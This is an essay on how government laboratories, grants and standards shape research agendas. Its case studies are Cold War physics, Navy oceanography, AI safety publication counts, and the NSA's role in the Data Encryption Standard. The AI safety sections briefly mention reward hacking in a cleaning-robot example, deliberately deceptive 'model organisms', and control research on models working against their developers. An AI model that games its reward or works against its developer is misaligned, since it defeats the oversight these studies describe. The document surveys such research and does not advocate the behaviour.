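# How government research laboratories change the problem agenda of AI safety

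## How a government laboratory can change what a field works on

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. Companies and universities have done most of this research. Between 2016 and 2026, defense research agencies, national laboratories and new government AI institutes also began to pay for safety research, test AI systems and employ researchers. Governments had entered other sciences in much the same way, and historians have argued for decades about how that affected those sciences.

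A field's problem agenda is the set of questions its researchers treat as worth working on, in rough order of importance. It shows in what they publish, what they teach graduate students and which work they choose over other work, though nobody writes it down.

A government can decide what its own laboratories work on. A navy, for example, can tell its laboratory to study sonar instead of ship hulls. The field's agenda changes only when people who could have worked on something else take up the problem, and the clearest sign of this is that they continue without the government's money. Many cases lie in between, since a university group on a navy grant is outside government but works on what the navy asked for. *Science on a Mission* (2021), by the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, is a long study of the US Navy's funding of oceanography. According to Jouvenet's review of the book,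 *L'océan sous surveillance* (2022), Oreskes wanted to know how this funding shaped what scientists worked on and, more importantly, what they came to want to work on.

### The public bodies and whom they serve

Public bodies serve different customers, so different questions look urgent to their staff. A national laboratory is a large research center that a government owns or sponsors, with a standing mission. Sandia and Los Alamos in the US work chiefly for the nuclear weapons program, and their permanent staff can stay with one problem for decades. A defense research agency mostly pays outside teams to solve military or intelligence problems, usually in programs of a few years. The best-known is DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which serves the armed forces.

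Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, intercept foreign communications and protect their own government's. Those duties can conflict, because a weakness in a widely used code helps an agency intercept messages but endangers everyone who relies on the code. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes agreed ways of measuring and building things, and it serves private industry as well as government departments. A state AI institute, the newest of the three, is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. It serves ministers and officials who must decide how to handle systems that private companies build.

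### Channels of influence

Grants are the most familiar channel. The Navy wanted to know how sound travels underwater, which depends on the water's temperature and salinity, so from the Second World War onward it paid for many expeditions to measure both. Jouvenet reports that oceanographers learned a great deal but worked on a narrower range of questions. The money also affected how they pictured the ocean. *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge's 2023 review of Oreskes's book of the same title, gives the example of the thermocline, the layer where temperature changes quickly with depth. The thermocline interfered with sonar, so the Navy paid people to study it, and that attention contributed to the Stommel–Arons model, a major theory of how deep water circulates.

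Governments also hire people, sometimes only for a summer. Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* describes the Summer Studies, first tried in 1948, in which a few dozen leading American scientists, mainly physicists, spent two or three months on one major defense problem. One of these studies produced the idea for the DEW Line, a chain of Arctic radar stations. The scientists influenced the government too, as some of the projects that followed reshaped American defenses in ways the military did not want.

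Some research depends on access that only a government can supply or obtain. Oceanographers needed a vessel that could reach the deep sea floor, and the Navy paid for one, the submersible *Alvin*, intending it for rescue and salvage. Scientists later used it to explore a mid-ocean ridge west of the Azores, where they found a rugged volcanic landscape instead of the calm, barren sea floor they had imagined. In AI safety, access to the model itself is often scarce, so early access to unreleased models matters to a body like the UK AI Security Institute.

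A public standard or test gives researchers a common target, as the Data Encryption Standard gave academic codebreakers in the 1970s. An evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, can have the same effect once developers start to report scores on it. Purchasing rules work more slowly. If a defense ministry will buy software only from firms that can show how they tested it, firms will hire people who know how to test software, and better ways of testing will become a respectable research topic.

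Secrecy can keep researchers without a clearance from working on a problem. In the 1950s and 1960s, oceanographers used Navy resources to map the sea floor but could not share the detailed maps. Geologists were better placed to interpret them, and Oreskes argues that the restriction delayed the modern theory of plate tectonics. Watkins and Ohnesorge note that some oceanographers got around the restriction by publishing the maps at a coarser resolution, which let outsiders see the overall picture without the details.

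### Verification, validation and neighboring terms

Government bodies bring their own vocabulary into a field, where some of the words already mean something else. People who simulate things they cannot easily test, such as nuclear weapons, distinguish between verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. For a program that predicts how far a submarine's noise carries through seawater, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its predictions with the real ocean for a stated use, since a program that works well in the deep Atlantic may be useless in a shallow bay. A program can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the predicted range may be, and why.

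Computer scientists more often use "verification" to mean formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. Someone might prove, for example, that the sonar program never reads outside its own memory. Such a proof covers every possible input, which testing rarely can, but it covers only what is in the specification, so the program's forecast of the ocean could still be badly wrong. Arms-control specialists use the same word for checking that a country is keeping an agreement.

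Assurance is the wider job of producing evidence that justifies relying on a system for a stated purpose. This evidence can include proofs, test results and inspection records. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

Safety concerns unacceptable harm, including harm that nobody intends, while security concerns people who attack or abuse a system on purpose. The crew has a safety problem if the sonar display freezes in cold weather, and a security problem if an enemy can fool it with a recorded noise. An AI researcher would add that a system that can be fooled this way lacks adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to mislead it. The usual way to look for such failures is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave. Alignment,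 research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, fits this vocabulary less well. Nobody has fully specified what people intend, so a formal proof has nothing complete to check a system against.

### Did military money redirect physics?

The best-known dispute over whether a funder can redirect a science concerns American physics after the Second World War. In a lecture, Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, reviews figures that the historian Paul Forman collected in a 1987 article, "Behind quantum electronics". US funding for basic physics, meaning open-ended research not aimed at a particular device, grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the war. In 1949, 96% of it came from defense-related agencies. That count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency responsible for the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 the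 share had reached 98%, although the government had set up a fully civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

Forman concluded that the money had shifted physicists' goal from understanding nature's laws to producing technical feats and gadgets. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* quotes him as writing that physicists enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy".

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he argued that physics flourished under them, including both high-energy particle physics and branches with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. Kevles called this a diversification and, according to Wang's summary, held that most physicists welcomed it and were not at all unhappy about contributing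 to national security. On this view, physicists kept control of their intellectual program, and the new branches added to the old ones, so there was no purer physics for the military to displace.

Wang's own case partly supports Kevles. In 1957 Stanford physicists asked three government agencies for a two-mile-long electron accelerator, estimated to cost $78 million to build, and offered little justification beyond its value to high-energy physics. Two years later President Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million for it, to show American scientific strength after the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The physicists got a machine they had designed for their own reasons. Cold War competition over particle accelerators, including a Soviet crash program, also helped, so the case is weak evidence about sciences that carried less national prestige.

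Later historians looked at individual scientists and found the line between military and fundamental work hard to draw. Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, examined quantum optics, a favorite example of those who think the military distorted physics. She found that the same people worked on military devices and foundational questions at the same time, and that each kind of work helped the other. Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016) reports a finding by the historian Benjamin Wilson that either side of this debate could cite. He found that the field of nonlinear optics grew out of the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders moved easily between secret contracts and open university research.

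Heyck and Kaiser (2010) survey two decades of such studies in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* and conclude that patronage made all kinds of research possible without determining its results. One of their examples is a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This finding is good evidence that the researchers were honest, but weaker evidence that they were free to set the agenda, because the military had paid for a study of Soviet society.

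Evidence of displaced work is harder to find, and the oceanographers Oreskes studied are a more useful case than the physicists. In 1965 one of them proposed using *Alvin* to observe a giant squid in its natural surroundings, but the Navy refused. Nobody photographed a live one underwater until a Japanese team did in 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Oreskes also makes the much larger claim that oceanographers could have put climate change at the center of their research at any point in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, and that the Navy's priorities kept them from it. Jouvenet finds the book convincing overall but is somewhat uneasy about drawing such broad conclusions from so few research centers.

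The two sciences may have had different kinds of patron. The Atomic Energy Commission was willing to fund accelerators even when it had no weapon in mind. The Navy dropped projects it no longer considered useful, even when scientists insisted on their intellectual value. If so, the share of a field's money that comes from defense is a poor guide to how far its agenda has moved. How closely the patron ties the money to its own mission matters more.

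### What it costs to move a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to change a researcher's topic, which historians can seldom do. He used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for work on a stated subject. Myers had data on 453 of these requests, typically worth $2 million to $3 million, and could see who applied and how much each request's subject differed from a scientist's earlier publications.

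To measure that distance Myers used a text-comparison algorithm. It rates two documents as similar when both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere:

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often the topic comes up in document x. Myers then assumed that a scientist applies when the expected gain exceeds the cost of applying. The gain depends on the money on offer, the number of likely rivals and the fit with the scientist's past work. That fit also affects the cost.

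The similarity of a scientist's past work to a call mattered far more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much money to get a scientist to move one standard deviation away from past work. The draft abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on an economics blog, put the increase at $1 million a year.

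One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The sample next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, all of which are still virology. Researchers stay close to their earlier work partly because of equipment, since single items in a biomedical laboratory often cost more than $100,000, and partly because of their specialized knowledge and preferences.

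Myers found that the high switching costs of targeted funding may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Switching costs may also be somewhat lower elsewhere, because NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding some of those areas for good reasons.

A bigger limit in applying the result to a young field is that it concerns researchers who already have a publication record, and graduate students have much less to give up by changing topics. By Kaiser's figures, the number of new physics doctorates in the US after the war grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined, so a patron could get the physicists it wanted by training them. Many AI safety researchers are early in their careers, so hiring and training may well shift the field's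 agenda for less money than grants to established professors.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Government spending on a topic is weak evidence that the field's agenda changed, because a bigger budget can expand a field without changing its questions or their order of priority. One has to know which problem gained or lost priority. One also has to know how the laboratory influenced the field, since a public standard gives outsiders something to work on, while a classified test may give them nothing.

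Researchers' own accounts are poor evidence of whether people outside government took the problem up. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge, Oreskes found that scientists whose work the Navy had shaped later described it as pure curiosity. This is the reverse of a common story about oceanographers, that they "painted their projects blue", dressing up ordinary science as naval research to get the money. What researchers do after the patron steps back is better evidence. When the Navy changed its funding policy from the 1970s, oceanographers proposed to measure the temperature of a warming ocean with sound, reusing instruments from submarine surveillance. Their purpose was new, but they were still using the Navy's tools on a problem close to the Navy's old one.

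The hardest question is whether the change would have happened anyway. Forman and Kevles disagree about this in the case of the Cold War, and it can't be tested directly. Partial evidence can come from a proposal that the patron turned down, a comparable country or institution that never had the patron's money, or a series of papers on the problem from before the government became involved.

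## What companies and universities study, and how government priorities differ

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a commonly cited list of AI safety problems, appeared when few government bodies had taken up the subject. In it, Amodei and colleagues set out technical problems that they thought were ready for experiments. They surveyed 170 papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), and focused on accidents, where a system built for a task its designer had in mind does something harmful and unexpected.

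*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists five AI safety problems, which can be illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase on its way to a spill (negative side effects), or throw a rug over the spill because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). Its owner can check only a little of its work, so it has to learn from limited supervision (scalable oversight). It needs to try new ways of cleaning without mopping an electrical socket (safe exploration). A robot trained in offices may also behave badly in a factory (robustness to distributional shift).

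Nobody attacks the robot in these examples or uses it as a weapon. The focus on accidents leaves out the hostile people who most concern defense and intelligence agencies. The five problems also do not include formal verification.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) examined research on robustness, interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) and reward learning (teaching a model what people want). They used a map from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers by their citations. CSET's summary reports eight clusters with a significant amount of this work. Because the study started from three chosen areas, it is a poor guide to what the field was neglecting.

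### What companies publish, and why

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers about building AI safely that three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers wrote the study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and assigned each paper to the single category that fitted it best.

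Enhancing human feedback, which means finding better ways for people to steer a model's training, accounted for 39% of the papers. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Robustness accounted for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%, and no other category had more than 4%. Only one paper was about "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. No papers covered the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or "control", which tries to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer.

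Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company gains from each kind of research. It may improve the firm's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback is the clearest example of improving products. In the best-known technique, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers first developed this for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Robustness research can open up markets that demand high reliability, such as surgical robots and driverless cars.

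Evaluations help a company satisfy regulators, and a company that designs the tests can also influence what regulators ask for. It has a reason to make the tests easy to pass. Paying an outside tester only partly solves this, since the tester may go easy on clients to keep their business. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it might be worthwhile for governments and philanthropists to support evaluation research even if companies were already doing a lot of it.

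They expected three subjects to progress slowly without outside money. The first is model organisms, because a company that builds them may learn of a danger in its own technology, and a court could later hold that knowledge against it. The second is bad interactions between several firms' AI systems, where blame is hard to assign, so no single firm has much reason to study the problem. The third is safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI, including systems that come with formal proofs, but does little for the products companies sell now.

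These motives don't fully explain what companies study. Interpretability benefits a company only indirectly, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect that company's values and history. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that ideas as well as money shaped companies' research. In their view, a philosophy concerned with existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) led companies to study the models themselves and pay less attention to how people use them.

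Companies also have unreleased models, records of how customers use their products and reports of what has gone wrong. Outsiders lack these, so companies should be best placed to study harm from AI in everyday use. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Their keyword search probably missed some papers, but the same method gave a share of only 6% for universities. Publishing evidence of harm can drive away a company's customers or help someone sue it, so access alone does not lead to published research.

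### What universities and conferences add

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers on generative AI overall. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

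Delaney and colleagues suggest in passing that interpretability may suit university researchers because it doesn't require the largest models, which they sometimes cannot get, and because it lends itself to publication. This fits what conferences accept. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about the safety of highly capable systems. Interpretability made up 35% of the safety papers, red-teaming 19% and alignment training 18%. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, which take few resources to produce, and about 1% involved studies of people.

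The leading AI companies contribute to some conference papers on AI safety, but only a small share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts safety papers at three major machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of roughly 2,300 papers, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers, since some papers may have had authors from more than one of them.

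In the same count, safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organization or funder on the count's list. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from researchers outside the established safety community, who could have worked on something else. This is good evidence that safety as a whole has moved up the agenda of machine learning, but little evidence of who caused the change.

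Some subjects that are prominent in public debate have few papers. Silva's count includes 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined, or 1.3% of the safety total. Of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count, 9 were on control, 5 on model organisms and 3 on biological risk.

The mix of topics was also changing before there was much evidence of government influence. Silva found that research aimed at understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining or testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Safety's share of all papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, just after the UK and the US founded their AI safety institutes. But chatbots were also spreading then, and Silva links the new subjects to them. More red-teaming after 2023 is therefore weak evidence that governments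 changed the agenda.

### Finding government in the data

Delaney and colleagues studied only companies, and Strauss and colleagues studied only companies and universities. Neither conference count gives a total for government bodies. A much broader count, *Still a drop in the bucket* by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, is among the top ten for highly cited articles. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) treats the UK AI Security Institute as part of the safety field and collects its papers alongside those of companies and nonprofits.

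*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The UK institute has the most staff of any organization on its technical safety list, with 50 people, ahead of Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30. The institute is one of three organizations on the list that specialize in evaluations, and it has half of their combined staff. The former US AI Safety Institute, with 10 people, is on a separate list of policy and governance organizations.

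These headcounts are rough guesses based on web searches and the organizations' own sites. A researcher at one university center on the list commented that its figure should be 18, not 10. Each organization is assigned only one specialty, so all of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability researchers even if some run evaluations. The UK institute's true share of evaluation work must be well below half.

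A head count is especially misleading for an agency that mainly funds outside researchers. The list has only one person at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but Delaney and colleagues report that ARIA is putting £59 million into AI with formal guarantees, one of the subjects they expected companies to neglect.

Beyond these figures, the only evidence of government priorities is what government bodies say they want. The UK AI Security Institute says it aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. AI Forge, a defense research effort, goes further and claims that industry neglects national-security problems.

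Published research appears to support that claim, but it can't show how much work companies do in private. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing AI capabilities in general but only 6 on whether models have dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Yet Silva notes that the safety policies of leading developers converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers may study these risks without publishing the work, partly because the details could help an attacker. They also report some tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, which Strauss and colleagues left out.

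The table below compares the three groups. Company percentages are shares of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. The university column mostly uses Silva's conference papers as a proxy, because no study gives a full breakdown for universities. "Count" marks a number of papers or staff, and "agenda" marks what an organization says it studies or funds.

| Topic | Companies | Universities | Government |
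|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 39%, on human feedback (count) | 18%, on alignment training (count) | UK institute's fund for alignment theory (agenda) |
| Interpretability | 24% (count) | 35% (count) | DARPA's research on explainable AI (agenda) |
| Evaluation | 11% (count) | 4% on harm and trustworthiness, 0.5% on dangerous capabilities (count) | About 50 technical staff at the UK institute (rough count) |
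| Robustness | 13% (count) | 6%, plus 19% on red-teaming (count) | DARPA's research on deceptive inputs (agenda) |
| Security, including weapons misuse | 3%, on removing dangerous knowledge from models (count) | 1 paper on biological risk (count) | National-security problems, as in AI Forge (agenda) |
| Formal verification | Part of the 3% on safety by design (count) | No figure, because Silva puts verification under reliability | £59 million from ARIA (agenda) |
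| Social harms | 8 papers on misinformation, from Strauss and colleagues (count) | 53 papers on misinformation, from the same study (count) | UK institute's research on human influence (agenda) |

The percentages come from different samples and categories, so small differences between the columns mean little. Companies and universities broadly favor the same topics. Government bodies share some of these preferences, but they differ most clearly in their interest in formal guarantees and weapons misuse, where the published counts are close to zero. The contrast is less clear for social harms. One UK AI Security Institute project from June 2026 tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, a topic fairly different from the discrimination and bias that many university researchers study.

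### How far to trust the counts

All of these studies depend on published work, so they miss research that is kept private. Delaney and colleagues think companies may hold back research on robustness because it could help people defeat their defenses. Google DeepMind's output of public papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention reports that it may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Secrecy distorts the counts even more for government, because a classified test of whether a model can help design a weapon would not appear in any of these databases. The counts will therefore tend to understate government work on the subjects where its priorities differ most.

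The choice of categories matters just as much. Silva compared results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly and include robustness, uncertainty and verification. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva's method put only 27% in that class, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two conference counts also differ on the field's early years. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work made up more than half of safety research in 2020, while in the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. Silva excluded robustness research on narrow vision models, and both counts had fewer than 40 safety papers for 2020, so neither gives a firm baseline for that year.

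Social harms are the hardest subject to place because many people who study them don't belong to the safety community. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Silva found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The gap exists partly because most work on social bias is defined as ethics, but it means a government body can look neglectful or balanced depending on which literature one compares it with.

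It is also hard to assign credit for papers with authors from several institutions, or for authors with several employers. Delaney and colleagues generally used the first author's affiliation, which is one reason they missed some of Google DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate. In the three-conference count, DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had an author on 107. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received half a paper. But they allowed each author only one employer, and chose a company or university from their own list whenever they could. Under that rule, a Berkeley professor with a second post at a national laboratory counts only for Berkeley.

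## Cryptography: the National Security Agency and the Data Encryption Standard

Some secret government work in cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, became public years later, so we can compare what government experts knew with what university researchers were finding at the time.

In the early 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) employed many of the leading American cryptographers, and universities did little research on cryptography. But banks and other businesses were starting to send sensitive data between computers. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the civilian agency now called NIST, asked the public to propose a cipher that anyone could use, and the first proposals were disappointing. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM answered a second call in 1974 with an algorithm from a family it had developed mainly for financial customers.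 NBS published the algorithm in 1975, held two public workshops on it in 1976 and issued it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

NBS relied on the NSA for advice. A declassified NSA history, quoted in an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, describes what followed. The agency gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked with the company to strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. It also tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The result would have suited the agency's work in both making and breaking codes, since only someone who could afford an enormous machine could break the cipher.

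### How the cipher works

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks, and the same key reverses the scrambling. DES works on 64-bit blocks, each holding eight letters of ordinary text, and its key is 56 bits long.

The cipher splits each block into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. In each round it stretches one half to 48 bits, combines it with 48 bits taken from the key and feeds the result through eight S-boxes (substitution boxes), small lookup tables that each take in six bits and return four. It then combines the output with the other half and swaps the halves. Without the S-boxes, an attacker who had some messages and their encrypted versions could find the key by solving simple equations.

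The security of DES therefore depended heavily on the numbers in those tables, and neither IBM nor the NSA fully explained how they had chosen them. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, or back door, that only the agency could use. They also thought the key was too short.

### The dispute over key length

A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Someone who has a message and its encrypted version can find the key by trying them all, given enough time. The National Bureau of Standards used the design of a machine for this search as the test problem at a 1976 workshop on advances in computing.

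Diffie and Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would test every key in 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. The computer security researcher Richard Clayton gives their cost estimate as $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford but was far too much for an ordinary thief. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machine would have needed about seven months for a 64-bit key and less than five minutes for the 48-bit key that the NSA wanted.

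Over the next two decades, researchers outside government kept designing cheaper machines. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1994) described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Government officials still spoke as if the job were far harder. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and its partners proved them wrong by building a machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

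The critics had been right about the key, but DES remained in use. In the foreword to *Cracking DES*, a book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using the cipher for decades because they had invested so much in equipment for it.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The suspicion about the S-boxes turned out differently. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was also faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds.

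The attacker first gets someone to encrypt pairs of chosen messages, called chosen plaintexts, and then studies the differences between the results. Write ⊕ for comparing two strings of bits and marking the places where they differ. DES uses the same operation to mix in the key, so for two inputs x and y and a piece of key k,

(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y

The key cancels out. The attacker may not know what goes into an S-box but does know how the two inputs differ.

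A six-bit input can take 64 values, and a four-bit output allows 16 differences. If an S-box spread differences evenly, each output difference would occur for 4 of the 64 inputs. In the first S-box of DES, one input difference produces a particular output difference for 16 of the 64. By linking such likely steps from round to round, the attacker can predict the difference near the end of the cipher. For each pair of messages, the attacker then tallies the values of the last round's key that fit the prediction, and with enough pairs the right value has a clearly higher count than the others.

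The probabilities of the steps multiply, so each added round makes the predicted difference rarer and the attack harder. When Biham and Shamir extended the attack to all 16 rounds, they needed 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, or about 140 trillion blocks. That is less work than trying every key, but no bank would encrypt a million gigabytes of data chosen by an attacker. They also noticed that small changes to DES made it much weaker. Its S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random tables would have.

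In May 1994 the IBM researcher Coppersmith disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. The company had kept quiet because publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. According to Schneier's widely read textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the fear was that this would weaken America's lead over other countries.

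Coppersmith was hardly neutral, and he acknowledged in a disclaimer that he helped design the S-boxes and has strong opinions about DES. But the main point does not depend on his word, because Biham and Shamir had measured the cipher's resistance before he disclosed anything. Shamir challenged him to say that he knew of no stronger attack on DES, and Coppersmith did not answer.

### What the standard gave researchers, and what secrecy cost them

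DES gave researchers outside government an exact specification of a commercially important cipher. They could also work up to the full problem, since breaking eight rounds was publishable even when all 16 were out of reach. Biham and Shamir worked at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The next big advance came in 1993, when Mitsuru Matsui of the Japanese company Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which looks for approximate equations linking the message, its encrypted form and the key. Schneier's *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* describes both differential and linear cryptanalysis as statistical, because they extract the key from large amounts of data. Matsui's attack needed about 2⁴³ messages, which the attacker didn't have to choose. The designers of DES seem not to have prepared for linear cryptanalysis.

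This meets the test of researchers taking up a problem without the patron's money. The claim that the government created academic cryptography is harder to defend. Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, in 1976, before DES became a standard. Diffie later testified that he worked on cryptography because he worried about privacy between people who would never meet. Universities would probably have taken up the subject anyway, but DES gave them a much more obvious block cipher to attack than they would otherwise have had.

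Secrecy delayed outside researchers by about sixteen years on differential cryptanalysis. Other designers published new ciphers without knowing about an attack that IBM had already learned to resist. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, complain that these ciphers rested on ad hoc arguments with no theory behind them. The eight-round version of one such cipher, FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, could be broken using a few thousand chosen messages. Public-key cryptography has a similar history. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, had discovered it in secret by the mid-1970s but could not say so until 1997.

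### The attempt at prior review

The NSA also tried to influence what outsiders published. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that cryptography papers might break export laws. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then began to argue publicly that open research could damage national security. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended voluntary prior review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. The government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions three years earlier and then withdrawn it.

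Some researchers sent in papers, but the scheme never became compulsory. CRYPTO, now one of the field's most important conferences, was first held the same year. According to Tomescu's *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, the mathematician Neal Koblitz regards its founding as an act of defiance.

The NSA also tried to influence cryptography through research grants. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) quotes an internal NSA history about the grant that led to RSA, the first widely used public-key system. The NSA had reviewed Ronald Rivest's application but missed the threat because the wording was so general. The Office of Naval Research had helped pay for the work, so Inman asked its director to consult the NSA on all such proposals in future. Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, also reports that in 1996 the NSA tried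 to block his grant from the civilian National Science Foundation. The program manager refused and told him about the attempt.

These episodes show that the NSA wanted control, but they are poor evidence that it got much, since RSA became public and Rogaway received his grant. However, nobody can count the proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected trouble.

### Open contests

When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it ran an international contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish and explain their designs, which rivals tried to break at public conferences. NIST accepted 15 candidates, narrowed them to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA still gave advice and tested how fast the finalists ran in hardware.

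The winning cipher reflects what researchers had learned from DES. Daemen and Rijmen built its S-box from a published formula and could state how well it resisted differential and linear attacks. A nonzero input difference produces any particular output difference for at most 4 of 256 inputs, or 1 in 64, compared with up to 1 in 4 for the first S-box of DES. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, and the 1998 machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every key of that length.

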